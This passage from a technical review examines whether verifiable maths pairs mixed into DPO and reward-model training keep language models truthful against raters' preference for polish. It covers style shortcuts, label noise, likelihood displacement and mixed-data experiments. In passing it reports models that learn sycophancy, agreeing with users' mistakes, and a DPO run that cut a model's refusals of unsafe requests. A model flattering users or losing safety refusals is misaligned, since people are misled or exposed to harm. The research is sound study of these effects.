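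This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Supervised fine-tuning on the retrieval-aided biographies exposed the model to the same unfamiliar facts, yet the score was only 2.2 points lower than after fine-tuning on its own biographies. Most of the damage appeared when DPO contrasted the two sources. Nobody had checked that each winner was more accurate than its loser, and the sources may have differed in detail or style as well as in accuracy. The model trained on this contrast made about 48 claims per biography, versus 36 for the model trained on its own ranked biographies, so it may have learned to write in more detail than its knowledge supported.

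### How style can give the label away

If winners and losers come from different sources, a model can learn to recognise the source and ignore correctness. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive how strong such a shortcut can be. Suppose a feature such as a bulleted list appears in a share w of winners and a share l of losers, independently of each other. The best guess at the winner from that feature alone is right with probability

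1/2 + |w − l| / 2

If 80% of winners and 30% of losers contain a list, a model can find the winner 75% of the time by picking the response with a list and choosing at random when both or neither has one. Collecting more pairs from the same sources doesn't fix this. An overall average can also hide the problem, for example if lists are more common among winners in maths but among losers in code.

Curci and colleagues studied preference pairs in which the larger of two models writes the winning response, as in the Olmo 3 preference set described earlier. When the models were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the winner was longer in 82% of pairs. For two combinations of models, they also trained a simple classifier to tell winners from losers on school maths problems using only formatting. It scored 83% for one combination and 100% for the other, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

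Taking both responses from one model avoids much of this if the settings are the same. *Icon²* (2025) warns that giving winners and losers different standing instructions or sampling settings can also leave superficial cues.

Length can reveal which answer is right. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, sampled solutions to competition maths problems from two small reasoning models. Wrong solutions averaged more than 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and correct ones fewer than 3,000. Much of this gap arises because hard problems lead to both long solutions and errors, and that part disappears when both responses answer the same problem. But among ten attempts at the same problem, ranked by length, accuracy was still highest for the shortest or second-shortest. In a set of test-checked programming pairs, *WorldPM* (2025) found a correlation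 of −0.6 between being correct and being longer for Claude 3 Haiku's responses. In a balanced set, that would mean the shorter program was correct in 80% of pairs.

The formula also helps in choosing between style-matched and truth-against-style pairs. In style-matched pairs, w equals l for every style feature, so style doesn't predict the label. If a set contains only truth-against-style pairs, the plainer response always wins, and a model could rank every pair correctly by preferring plain writing, without learning anything about truth. Such pairs can counteract a preference for polish in the subjective data, but they need to be balanced by pairs in which the correct response is more polished.

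In the nine pairings that Liu and colleagues used in RM-Bench, each of the three styles is equally common among winners and losers. A developer could build training pairs the same way, but would have to check that the rewriting hadn't introduced or removed any errors.

Matching only the average length is a weaker remedy. *More is Less* (2025) did this in safety training, where winners and losers came from different models, and the trained model remained vulnerable to attack. Two responses in a pair can still differ in length when the averages are equal, and other differences between the sources can still distinguish the winner.

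### What checking errors do to the pairs

If the checker rejects a correct response, both responses in the pair may be correct, and the one in the format the checker accepts wins. If it accepts a wrong response, both may be wrong. The label is reversed, so that a wrong response beats a correct one, only if the checker makes both mistakes on the same pair or the answer key is wrong.

Pairs with two correct responses could be common. Suppose a model solves a problem in 80% of its attempts and the checker rejects 14% of the correct ones, the average that Huang and colleagues found. The checker then rejects 11.2% of all attempts even though they are correct, along with the 20% that are wrong, so about 36% of the rejected responses are correct. Similarly, an audit cited by Gupta and Joshi found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Pairing these with other correct responses teaches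 the model to prefer one notation over another. A developer can reduce the number of such pairs by having a second model recheck the rejected responses, and can discard any doubtful ones because most problems yield more pairs than training needs.

Wrong answer keys are harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. PRM800K is the set of maths pairs that slightly lowered truthfulness in the comparison by Ivison and colleagues.

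To see what fully reversed labels do, suppose that 5% of pairs are reversed at random. Let d be the reward of the correct response minus that of the incorrect one. The average Bradley–Terry loss is

−0.95 × log sigmoid(d) − 0.05 × log sigmoid(−d)

With 5% of the labels reversed, the expected loss is lowest when sigmoid(d) = 0.95, which gives d = ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.94. With 1% reversed, it is lowest at d = 4.60, and with 20% reversed, at d = 1.39. Without reversed labels, the loss would keep falling as d grew.

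For a reward model, a ceiling of 2.94 means that a wrong answer could still score higher if its polish were worth more than 2.94 points. The ceiling matters less in DPO, because a small β lets even a capped reward margin change the policy a lot. With β at 0.1, the policy could multiply the reference model's odds of the correct response by 19¹⁰, or about six trillion. The ceiling also holds only if the model can't tell which pairs are reversed. A large model trained for long enough on a small set might memorise the reversed pairs.

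Two changes to the DPO loss address reversed labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) describes a "conservative" loss, which gives a weight of 1 − ε to the usual loss and ε to the loss with winner and loser swapped, where ε is the assumed error rate. This guards against overconfidence but does not undo the errors. If 5% of labels are already reversed and ε is 0.05, the ceiling falls further, to about 2.25. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents a version that subtracts the swapped loss instead:

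((1 − ε) × usual loss − ε × swapped loss) / (1 − 2ε)

This equals the loss on clean labels when averaged over random reversals at rate ε, so the ceiling disappears. The formula fails at ε = 0.5 because the labels then contain no information.

Both versions treat errors as random, but many checking errors follow a pattern. If a checker always rejects answers in an unexpected notation, every such error pushes the model in the same direction, and no correction based on a single error rate can remove that bias.

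## What the added pairs change in the learned reward

Added pairs protect truthfulness only if they change how the reward trades correctness against polish. An invented model with two features shows when this happens. Suppose every response is either true or false, and either polished or plain, and the reward is

reward = w_t × truth + w_s × style

Truth is 1 for a true response and 0 for a false one, and style is 1 for a polished response and 0 for a plain one. Training sets their weights, w_t and w_s. Suppose raters choose a polished false response over a plain true one 70% of the time. That figure is an assumption, but the top-scoring reward model that Liu and colleagues tested on RM-Bench did about as badly on hard maths pairs.

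Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 70% win rate means w_s − w_t = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. The raters' choices determine only this difference. Weights of 0 for truth and 0.847 for style match the win rate, and so do weights of 10 and 10.847.

### Style-matched pairs and ties

If we add style-matched pairs in which the true response wins 95% of the time, with checking errors accounting for the other 5%, the truth weight becomes 2.94. Style cancels out of these pairs, so they determine the truth weight alone, and 2.94 is the reward gap that gives a 95% win rate. The raters' choices still determine the difference between the two weights, so the style weight rises too, to 3.79, and the polished falsehood still wins 70% of the time. Adding more style-matched pairs makes no difference, because two weights are enough to match the win rates in both sets of data exactly. The reward would score well on a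 test made of style-matched pairs but would still favour polished falsehoods over plain truths.

The outcome is better if other data limit the style weight. Suppose raters also compare polished and plain responses that are equally true, and again choose the polished one 70% of the time, so truth has no influence on their choices. No pair of weights for truth and style can fit all the data exactly. With 1,000 conflicts between truth and style, 1,000 equally true pairs and 1,000 style-matched pairs, the best fit is 1.44 for truth and 1.67 for style, and the polished falsehood wins 56% of the time. With an unlimited supply of style-matched pairs, it would still win 46% of the time.

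A developer can also reduce the style weight directly by adding ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ in style. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) let each response in a tie win half the time, so that style doesn't predict the winner. In their theory, a reward comes to rely on polish if winners are more polished on average, or if polish tends to accompany real quality, so that training attributes some of quality's effect to polish.

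The push from a tie is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. It is zero when the model rewards both styles equally, and it grows as the model rewards one more than the other. Moya and colleagues therefore selected the ties with the largest differences, which reduced the reliance on style about as much as random selection did, but with fewer ties.

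Their analysis assumes that preferences depend only on substance and that style is merely correlated with it. In the invented model, raters choose polish over truth, and ties alone cannot correct that. With only conflicts and ties in the data, the style weight would fall to zero and the truth weight to −0.847, so the reward would penalise truth and the polished falsehood would still win 70% of the time. Ties work better alongside style-matched pairs. With 1,000 of each added to 1,000 conflicts, the falsehood wins 48% of the time.

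*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) combines pairs that have a known winner with pairs labeled as ties. To make the first kind, a language model improves or degrades an answer in one substantive respect while trying to keep everything else the same, and the better version is labeled the winner. To make ties, the method takes two answers to one question and attaches them to an unrelated question, where neither is useful. If a reward model had learned to give higher scores to answers with bullet points, these ties would train it not to do so when the content is irrelevant.

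In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained a model to answer questions about a set of documents, with the answer key's response as the winner and the model's own response as the loser. In about two thirds of the pairs, the model's response was also factually correct, so the pair was tied on correctness and differed mainly in style. They reversed the label on those pairs and gave each a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs with a factual difference. If two pairs in five have such a difference, each of the other three gets a weight of 2/3. The two ordinary pairs then push toward the answer key's style with a total strength of 2, and the three reversed pairs push against it with the same total strength, 3 × 2/3 = 2.

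The corrected version of DPO improved accuracy, while standard DPO with the same winning answers did not. But the cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if style differs in the same way in every pair. The second condition is more plausible for answers that all follow one template than for ordinary chat.

### Truth-against-style pairs

Truth-against-style pairs pose the same comparison that raters got wrong, so their results count directly against the raters' choices. If added pairs make up a share a of all such conflicts, and truth wins 95% of them, then truth wins overall with probability

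0.3 × (1 − a) + 0.95 × a = 0.3 + 0.65a

This reaches 0.5 when a is about 31%. Suppose a subjective data set has 10,000 pairs, of which 1,000 are conflicts, and the responses in each of the other 9,000 are equally true. Adding about 444 pairs is then enough to reach 0.5, which is only 4% of the enlarged data set. So few are enough because the checked labels are more one-sided than the raters' choices. On average, each added pair adds 0.9 to truth's wins minus its losses, while each subjective conflict subtracts only 0.4.

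Getting truth to win more than half of conflicts takes more added pairs. It wins 70% with 1,600 added pairs, 80% with about 3,300 and 90% with 12,000, and it can never win more than 95%. To choose a number, a developer also needs to know how many conflicts the subjective data contain and how often the falsehood wins them, which requires fact-checking at least a sample of the subjective pairs.

The 9,000 equally true pairs determine the style weight, so the reward can fit the added pairs only by giving truth more weight. Without them, it could reach the same even split by giving style less weight, and truth might still have no effect on which of two equally polished responses scores higher.

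### Separate rules for separate prompts

So far the reward has had the same two weights for every prompt. In practice, the subjective conflicts would often come from chat, and the added pairs from sums or other questions with an answer key. If the reward can have different weights for each type of prompt, it can favour truth by 2.94 on sums and style by 0.847 in chat, and fit both sets of data perfectly.

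Training favours the solution with separate weights because it gives a lower loss. With one set of weights and 444 added pairs, the reward gives each side of every conflict a 50% chance of winning, and the average loss is 0.693. With separate weights, the average loss over the same pairs falls to 0.484. But the polished falsehood again wins 70% of the time in chat, as it did without the added pairs. The added pairs therefore no longer protect truthfulness in chat, where the developer wanted it protected, and a test on sums would not reveal the failure.

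Some developers deliberately build in separate rules for different tasks. *RM-R1* (2025) describes a reward model that first classifies each task as "reasoning" or "chat". For reasoning tasks, such as maths, code and questions that need specialist knowledge, the model solves the problem itself and judges the responses mainly on correctness. For chat, it writes criteria to suit the request and judges the responses against them. This is a sensible way to judge very different tasks, and the criteria for a chat task may well include accuracy. But a cover letter that contains a sum could be classified as either, and a wrong total might count for much less if the task is treated as chat.

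Anchoring therefore depends on the model using the same features across prompt types. The feature it learns to reward in correct sums must also distinguish true from false claims in chat, and must affect the reward there too. The preference loss doesn't guarantee this. If the model has no internal signal for whether a particular chat claim is true, even a large weight on truth won't help it judge that claim.

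Sharing may also be partial. Suppose the truth weight is u + v₁ for sums and u + v₂ for chat, and training adjusts all three numbers at the same rate. A pair about a sum then raises u and v₁ equally, so the truth weight for chat initially rises half as much as the truth weight for sums. If training continues for long enough, the chat pairs lower v₂ until the learned reward matches the raters' 70% again. Real training usually stops well short of a perfect fit, so some of the protection could survive, but how much would have to be measured in real models.

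### How DPO weights each pair

In DPO the policy supplies the reward, so the same trade-offs apply, but how training proceeds also matters. Write m for the margin, which is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, so that the loss is −log sigmoid(m). The slope of sigmoid(m) is sigmoid(m) × sigmoid(−m), so the slope of the loss is −sigmoid(−m). The reference probabilities q are frozen, which means that only p(a) and p(b) respond to a change in the policy's parameters. The chain rule then gives

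gradient of the loss = −β × sigmoid(−m) × (g_a − g_b)

where g_a and g_b are the gradients of log p(a) and log p(b), the directions in which a change to the parameters raises each of them fastest. The factor sigmoid(−m) is the pair's weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this factor could make the model degenerate.

A pair's weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. Pairs with consistent labels, which include most checked pairs, therefore lose most of their influence as the model learns them.

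Pairs on which raters disagree keep their weight. If raters split 70 to 30 on some kind of response, the margin settles at 0.847. Each majority choice then has a weight of 0.3 and each minority choice a weight of 0.7, so the two groups push the margin equally hard in opposite directions, and the average weight is 0.42. If nine pairs in ten are like this and the tenth is a checked pair with a margin of 3, the checked pairs supply only about 1% of the total weight.

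That figure overstates the danger, because the updates from the disputed pairs largely cancel out. The fading is also reversible, since a checked pair's weight grows again if the subjective pairs start to shrink its margin. But this helps only if training returns to the same pair or a similar one, and many DPO runs go through the data just once.

### How the correct answer can become less likely

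The margin can grow even as the correct answer becomes less probable. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.30, a particular wrong answer 0.30, and all other answers 0.40. After training, these probabilities are 0.15, 0.01 and 0.84. The correct answer is now half as likely as before and the wrong one a thirtieth as likely, so with β at 0.1 the margin rises from 0 to 0.27 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.57. The lost probability has moved to the other answers, which may be right or wrong.

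The gradient shows when this happens. After one small training step on a pair, the change in log p(a) is proportional to

g_a · g_a − g_a · g_b

The first term is the squared length of the winner's gradient, and the second measures how much the two gradients point the same way. The winner's probability falls if the second term is larger. This requires the gradients to be similar, so that lowering the loser's probability also lowers the winner's, and the loser's gradient to be longer. The margin still grows, because its change is proportional to the squared length of g_a − g_b, which cannot be negative. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise concludes that the similarity of the gradients determines whether the preferred response becomes more or less likely, while the starting probabilities determine by how much.

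Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the effect likelihood displacement and show that it can shift a model toward answers that mean the opposite of the preferred one. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers, and when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

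Razin and colleagues found that the winner tends to lose more probability the more similar the two responses are in the model's internal representations. Style-matched pairs are attractive for anchoring because the responses differ in little except correctness, but that similarity may also make them prone to displacement in DPO. If two cover letters are identical up to the total, the shared opening cancels out of the loss, so nothing in the loss keeps that opening likely. The researchers prevented the damage in their refusal experiment by removing the most similar pairs, but the same filter might discard the anchoring pairs that best isolate truth.

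Displacement also occurs with ordinary verifiable pairs. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school maths problems from Llama-2-70B-chat and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. Under DPO, the log probability of the correct solutions fell as their margin over the incorrect ones grew. Accuracy on new problems still rose from 55.6% to 61.8%, so some of the lost probability may have gone to other correct solutions.

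They then added a likelihood term, which directly rewards the model for making the winning solution more probable:

loss = DPO loss − α × log p(a) / (length of a)

With α at 1, training on the same pairs made the correct solutions more likely and raised accuracy to 73.1%. Fine-tuning on only the correct solutions gave 65.2%, so the wrong solutions were useful too. Pang and colleagues observed that this fine-tuning also made the wrong solutions more likely, presumably because they share so much text with the correct ones.

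The likelihood term also has drawbacks. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that its weight, α, stays fixed while the DPO weight shrinks, so the term increasingly dominates the update and the risk of overfitting grows. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, adding such a term was also less effective than removing similar pairs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 papers on falling probabilities but still describes the theoretical understanding as partial.

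*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes how the probability can move to outputs that the model already produces with high confidence. If a popular misconception is one of these outputs, a pair that lowers the probability of a different wrong answer could make the misconception more common. This is a conjecture, but a developer can test it by sampling fresh answers to the training questions instead of only comparing the two answers in each pair.

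### Rankings that training does not reverse

If the reference model assigns a higher probability to the polished falsehood than to the plain truth, DPO can give the truth the higher implicit reward and still leave it less likely than the falsehood. Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the truth's implicit reward exceeds the falsehood's by βc, where c is the log of q(b)/q(a), the reference model's odds in favour of the wrong answer b over the right answer a. At that point the loss has fallen to −log sigmoid(βc).

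For long responses, c can easily be large. If the correct response is 100 tokens longer and each extra token lowers its log probability by 0.5, c is 50. With β at 0.1, the margin has to reach 5 before the ranking flips, and the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.007. By that point, the pair's weight is about 75 times smaller than at the start.

This helps to explain why DPO rarely corrected wrong rankings in Chen and colleagues' experiments. When they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human preference pairs, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs by the time validation loss was lowest, when training would normally stop. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening margins on pairs already ranked correctly.

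Higher ranking accuracy does not always mean better responses, though. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose along with the share of the model's responses that a GPT-4 judge preferred to a baseline, but later it kept rising while that share fell. A developer who trained long enough to reverse every wrong ranking could therefore end up with a worse model. Chen and colleagues suggest starting from a stronger reference model or using fresh on-policy pairs.

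One response to this finding is to give less weight to pairs that the model gets badly wrong. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each pair's loss by a factor that shrinks when the implicit rewards strongly favour the rejected response. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares responses with a fixed set of answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way won 54.7% of comparisons after correction for length, against 48.2% with DPO. Giving misranked pairs extra weight instead produced worse results than DPO.

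This may work well for subjective data, where a badly misranked pair often has a doubtful label. It is riskier for checked pairs, because anchoring is meant to remove falsehoods that the model strongly favours. The AlpacaEval score can't resolve this, because it measures a judge's preferences rather than truth.

### Weighting the checked pairs

The simplest way to strengthen checked pairs is to multiply their loss by a number λ. In the two-feature model, this has the same effect as making λ copies of each pair, so 111 truth-against-style pairs with a weight of 4 can replace 444 with a weight of 1. A larger λ also offsets the fading in DPO. With λ at 10, a checked pair at a margin of 3 affects the update about as much as an ordinary new pair. Requiring checked pairs to reach a larger margin would similarly keep their weights up.

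But weighting also multiplies any errors in checking the answers, and it adds no variety to the pairs. Nor does it help if the reward has learned separate rules for chat and sums. Weights used only for chat do not appear in the loss on sums, so no value of λ can change them.

The weight can also vary during training. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, do this in a method that compares several responses to each problem at once and arranges them in a graph, with arrows from better responses to worse ones. They call one part of it ground-truth anchoring, although the rest of their training data is checked as well. It adds a verified solution to the graph, with the loss

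anchor loss = −s* + log(e^(s*) + sum of e^(s) over the worse responses)

Here s* is the implicit reward of the verified solution, and s is that of a worse response. With one worse response, this is the ordinary DPO loss. With seven, the gradient with respect to s* initially has magnitude 7/8 instead of 1/2, because the verified solution starts with one eighth of the softmax probability.

In their experiment on school maths problems, λ for this term fell steadily from 2.5 to 1. Early in training few of the model's own responses are correct, so the verified solution provides much of the signal about what a good answer looks like. Later the model supplies more correct responses itself, and a lower weight leaves it freer to find its own solutions. The accuracy figures for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fit this explanation:

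| Sampled responses per problem | Accuracy without the anchor term | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.78% | 91.81% |
| 4 | 92.04% | 92.12% |
| 6 | 92.13% | 92.65% |
| 8 | 92.42% | 92.75% |

The term added three points with two sampled responses and almost nothing with eight. The gain with eight was larger on harder competition problems, where accuracy rose from 87.4% to 88.9%. Part of the benefit may come from the format of the verified solutions, which Liu, Sun and colleagues had wrapped in the model's own style of reasoning.

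The falling schedule suits training in which every comparison rewards correctness. When the mixture includes subjective pairs, the push toward polish continues until training ends, and the model's own chat responses do not become a substitute for checked answers, so lowering λ could weaken the protection while the drift continues. A constant weight, or one that rises when accuracy on held-out questions starts to fall, seems a better starting point for such mixtures, but *Beyond Pairs* tests neither and covers only maths and code.

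## Experiments that mix maths pairs with chat preferences

The closest test of this approach comes from Lanchantin and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths pairs with checked answers, on subjective chat pairs, or on both together. Training on chat pairs alone cut the model's accuracy on competition maths by 12 points. With maths pairs in every batch, accuracy rose by 10 points instead, and chat scores were no worse than after training on chat alone.

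### Maths pairs, chat pairs or both

These runs all used online DPO. The maths pairs again came from checked answers to NuminaMath problems. The chat prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The reward model Athene-RM-8B scored several responses to each chat prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses formed the pair.

The mixed run used 100,000 maths prompts and 50,000 chat prompts. Only about half of the maths prompts produced a pair, so the batches contained roughly equal numbers of maths and chat pairs. The experiment didn't test whether a small minority of checked pairs would be enough.

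The researchers measured chat quality with AlpacaEval, corrected for length, and Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder prompts. GPT-4o judged the responses in both. AMC23, like MATH500, consists of competition maths problems.

| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
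| Maths only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Both in every batch | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| Maths first, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Chat first, then maths | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |

The mixed model did about as well at maths as the model trained on maths alone. The 1.4-point gap on MATH500 is within the sampling error, although that error covers only the random choice of answers, not differences between repeated training runs.

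The mixed model scored higher on chat than the chat-only model, but the maths pairs may not be the reason. The chat-only run repeated the same 1,000 prompts many times, while the mixed run had 50,000 prompts. A better comparison may be the model trained on maths and then on 100,000 chat prompts, which scored 61.2 on Arena-Hard, four points more than the mixed model. Mixing may therefore have slightly reduced chat quality.

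Some of the AlpacaEval figures also look mislabelled. For the starting model and the chat-only model, Lanchantin and colleagues elsewhere report AlpacaEval scores of 21.3 and 60.1 with the same judge, and they list 32.0 and 62.8 as Arena-Hard scores from an older judge. In the Arena-Hard column, which has no such conflict, the mixed model scores nearly seven points above the chat-only one, so the finding that mixing did at least as well as the chat-only run still holds.

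The results also show that a model can score higher with a judge while being much less accurate. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on maths and then chat beat Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, by 61.2 to 56.4, but solved about half as many MATH500 problems (33.3% compared with 67.2%).

### Why the order matters

Maths training gave no lasting protection when chat training followed it. Accuracy on MATH500 was 58.7% after maths training but fell to 33.3% after chat training, about the same as in the model that had never trained on the maths pairs. When chat training came first, maths training brought accuracy back up from 35.0% to 54.7%, and the chat scores rose as well.

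This fits the way DPO weights pairs, since a maths pair in the mixture regains weight when chat training shrinks its margin. Online training adds a second corrective effect. A problem that the model always solves yields no pairs, but it yields them again if the model starts to get it wrong sometimes. Both effects stop once the maths prompts are removed.

Different settings may have exaggerated the contrast between the two orders. The chat stage used a β of 0.01 and the maths stage used 0.1, so the model was freer to move away from its reference during the chat stage. But the mixed run also used 0.01, so a larger β can't explain why it kept its accuracy.

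### What protected the accuracy

The checked labels may not be what protected the model. The maths prompts may have helped simply as rehearsal, by keeping the model in practice at writing out solutions. They also took up about half of each batch, which diluted the chat pairs. A control could add the same number of maths pairs but choose the winners with the reward model or at random. Lanchantin and colleagues did not run this control.

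The cause of the original loss is also uncertain. Responses generally grew longer during chat training, which the researchers attribute to the reward model's bias toward length. Longer, more conversational answers might contain worse reasoning. But the maths prompt specifies a fixed form for the final answer, so some of the lost points could come from correct answers that the checker no longer recognised. If so, part of the maths pairs' benefit would have come from keeping answers in that form.

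The choice of checkpoint gave the mixed model an advantage in maths. The researchers kept the checkpoint with the best reward on chat prompts for the chat-only run, and the one with the best average across chat and maths for the mixed run. This can't fully explain the mixed model's better maths results, because they also used the average for the maths-then-chat run, and its maths accuracy still collapsed.

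These results come from one starting model and one chat reward model, so it is hard to say how common the problem is. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), chat-only training with a different reward model did not harm maths performance.

Nobody measured truthfulness in chat, which is the biggest gap for the purposes of anchoring. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard record which response a judge prefers. They also contain maths and coding prompts, which Lanchantin and colleagues say is why chat scores rose when maths training came second. The mixed model could have kept its maths skill and still put wrong totals in cover letters or agreed with users' mistakes.

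### Online and offline training

The same researchers compared offline and online training for each kind of pair separately, and chat benefited more from online training than maths did. With GPT-4o as the judge, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 21.3% to 38.3% with offline DPO and to 60.1% with online DPO. On MATH500, online training scored only five points higher than offline training.

In both chat and maths training, the copy of the model that generated responses did not need the latest weights at every step. For chat, updating it every 5 steps gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 60.7%, and updating it every 10 steps gave 59.4%. Updating it every 100 steps had worked well for maths but made chat training unstable. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average for the same prompt, scored 55.0% on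 AlpacaEval and 58.1% on MATH500.

To save computing power, they tried the mixture only with online DPO, so their result is less informative for a developer who trains offline on a fixed set of pairs. Fixed maths pairs can't be updated as the model's mistakes change, so they might protect its maths ability less. But offline chat training had a much weaker effect on chat scores, so it may also damage maths ability less.

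### Mixing rewards in reinforcement learning

*HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) describes a similar problem in training NAVER Cloud's Korean and English reasoning model. The developers first used RLVR on maths, code and multiple-choice questions, then reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to the preferences of expert raters and judge models. Reasoning got slightly worse during the second stage, so they put both kinds of prompt in every batch, and they report that this kept the gains from both.

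They give no figures for the decline or the recovery, and they used GRPO, which learns from rewards rather than pairs. Their KL penalty may also have contributed to the decline. During preference training, it held the model close to the checkpoint from before RLVR, which would have pulled the model back toward weaker reasoning. Human preferences may therefore have caused only part of the decline.

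*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) reports results for a mixture, again with GRPO, on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Training on 10,000 maths prompts gave an average of 51.9% across six maths tests. Replacing half of them with open-ended prompts and scoring the responses with a reward model lowered the average to 50.4%. Scoring those responses against reference answers instead kept the average at 51.9%. Half the maths data was enough to keep nearly all of the benefit, but this comparison does not measure how much damage the open-ended prompts would have done alone.

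Mixing can also keep training on checkable rewards from harming style. In one experiment in *Olmo 3*, a model trained only on instructions with constraints that a program can check got better at meeting them, but its AlpacaEval score fell. Training on a mixture that included chat prompts, scored by a judge model, avoided this trade-off. *Olmo 3* also reports that training on maths alone and then switching to a mixture without maths worked less well, which is consistent with the order effect in the DPO runs.

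### Checkable prompts in published preference data

Open recipes include many preference pairs with prompts whose answers can be checked, but their developers have often left the checking to a later stage. In an early example, Tülu 3 (2024), the developers tried adding preference pairs built on synthetic maths and coding prompts. They left both sets out because neither improved the skill it targeted and both slightly lowered the average score across tests.

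The developers also made pairs for instructions with checkable constraints. Keeping only the pairs whose winner passed the check raised the score on IFEval, which tests such constraints, by only one point and slightly lowered the average. The final mixture contains the unfiltered version. The developers checked only the winner, and the loser might have met the constraints too, so the experiment did not fully test verifiable pairs. They used maths problems with answer keys in the next stage, RLVR.

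A year later, the developers of the Olmo 3 Instruct models made a similar choice. By the counts in *Olmo 3*, about 10% of the 260,000 prompts in their preference data concern maths, 16% concern code and another 16% contain precise constraints. But the preferred response in each pair is either the one from the stronger of two models or the one a GPT judge chose. The developers check answers only in the reinforcement learning that follows.

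These unchecked labels still improved maths accuracy. In a development test, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH competition problems rose from 65.5% to 79.1% with pairs that contrast a large model's responses with a small one's, to 72.6% with the best GPT-judged pairs, and to 80.0% with both kinds.

One likely reason is that on hard problems, model size is a good guide to which answer is right. Of the two models that wrote the pairs for Olmo 3's reasoning version, the larger solves 71.0% of the problems in AIME 2025, a maths competition, and the smaller solves 15.2%. If their successes were independent, exactly one answer would be correct in about 65% of pairs, and the larger model would have written the correct answer in 93% of those. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit of checked maths pairs without checking the answers.

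The drawback is that every other difference between the two models also affects the labels. For example, Blank and colleagues traced sycophancy to Olmo 3 pairs in which the preferred responses came from a model more prone to giving in to users. Better maths scores are not evidence that a model has avoided this kind of drift.

The Olmo 3 developers did limit one difference in style, the length of the responses. In a fifth of the unfiltered pairs, the preferred response was more than about 540 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat prompts and conversations with several turns, they kept only pairs whose responses differed by at most 100 tokens. The resulting model wrote shorter answers and at first scored lower on maths, but after reinforcement learning it did better than a model trained without the limit. They also found that adding more coding prompts lowered coding scores, so the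 number of prompts on a subject is a poor guide to what a model learns about it.

Accuracy can fall during preference training for reasons other than the preferences. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on the Olmo 3 reasoning pairs with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. At first, DPO lowered the model's accuracy. The same recipe had not done this to an ordinary model, so the developers suspected the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the sub-networks. When they switched these mechanisms off, DPO improved the responses and preserved reasoning. Adding pairs with checked answers might have hidden this fault without fixing it.

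### Five open data sets compared

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the prompts in five open preference sets by task. Requests for information were the largest group in each of the four general sets, at 37% to 51% of prompts. Maths made up 29% of ORPO, a general-purpose mixture, and 17% of the Tülu 3 data. The fifth set, Code-Preference-Pairs, contains only code.

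These shares are approximate at best. Elsewhere, the same paper gives the maths share of the Tülu 3 data as 5.3%, less than a third of the other figure. Neither figure measures how many winners are correct. When Djuhera and colleagues scored the pairs with a separate reward model, it agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in each of the four general sets. Some of the disputed labels may be wrong, but the reward model may also be biased. It agreed more often with the code labels, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easier to recognise.

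They then used DPO to train two models on each set, one based on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen2.5 7B. Accuracy on two maths tests rose in all 20 comparisons, though sometimes by only a fraction of a point, and TruthfulQA scores rose in all ten. By contrast, maths accuracy fell by 12 points in the chat-only run by Lanchantin and colleagues, where the model trained online for 1,500 steps against a single reward model. Such intensive optimisation may have caused most of the damage that maths pairs prevented there. If so, a developer who trains offline on a broad published set may have little loss of maths accuracy to prevent.

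A higher TruthfulQA score did not always mean a better model. Training on Code-Preference-Pairs raised the Llama model's score from 46.8 to 56.2 but lowered its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 55.0% to 45.1%. The Qwen model's scores on both tests changed by less than half a point. A developer who looked only at TruthfulQA might have concluded that code pairs make Llama much more truthful.

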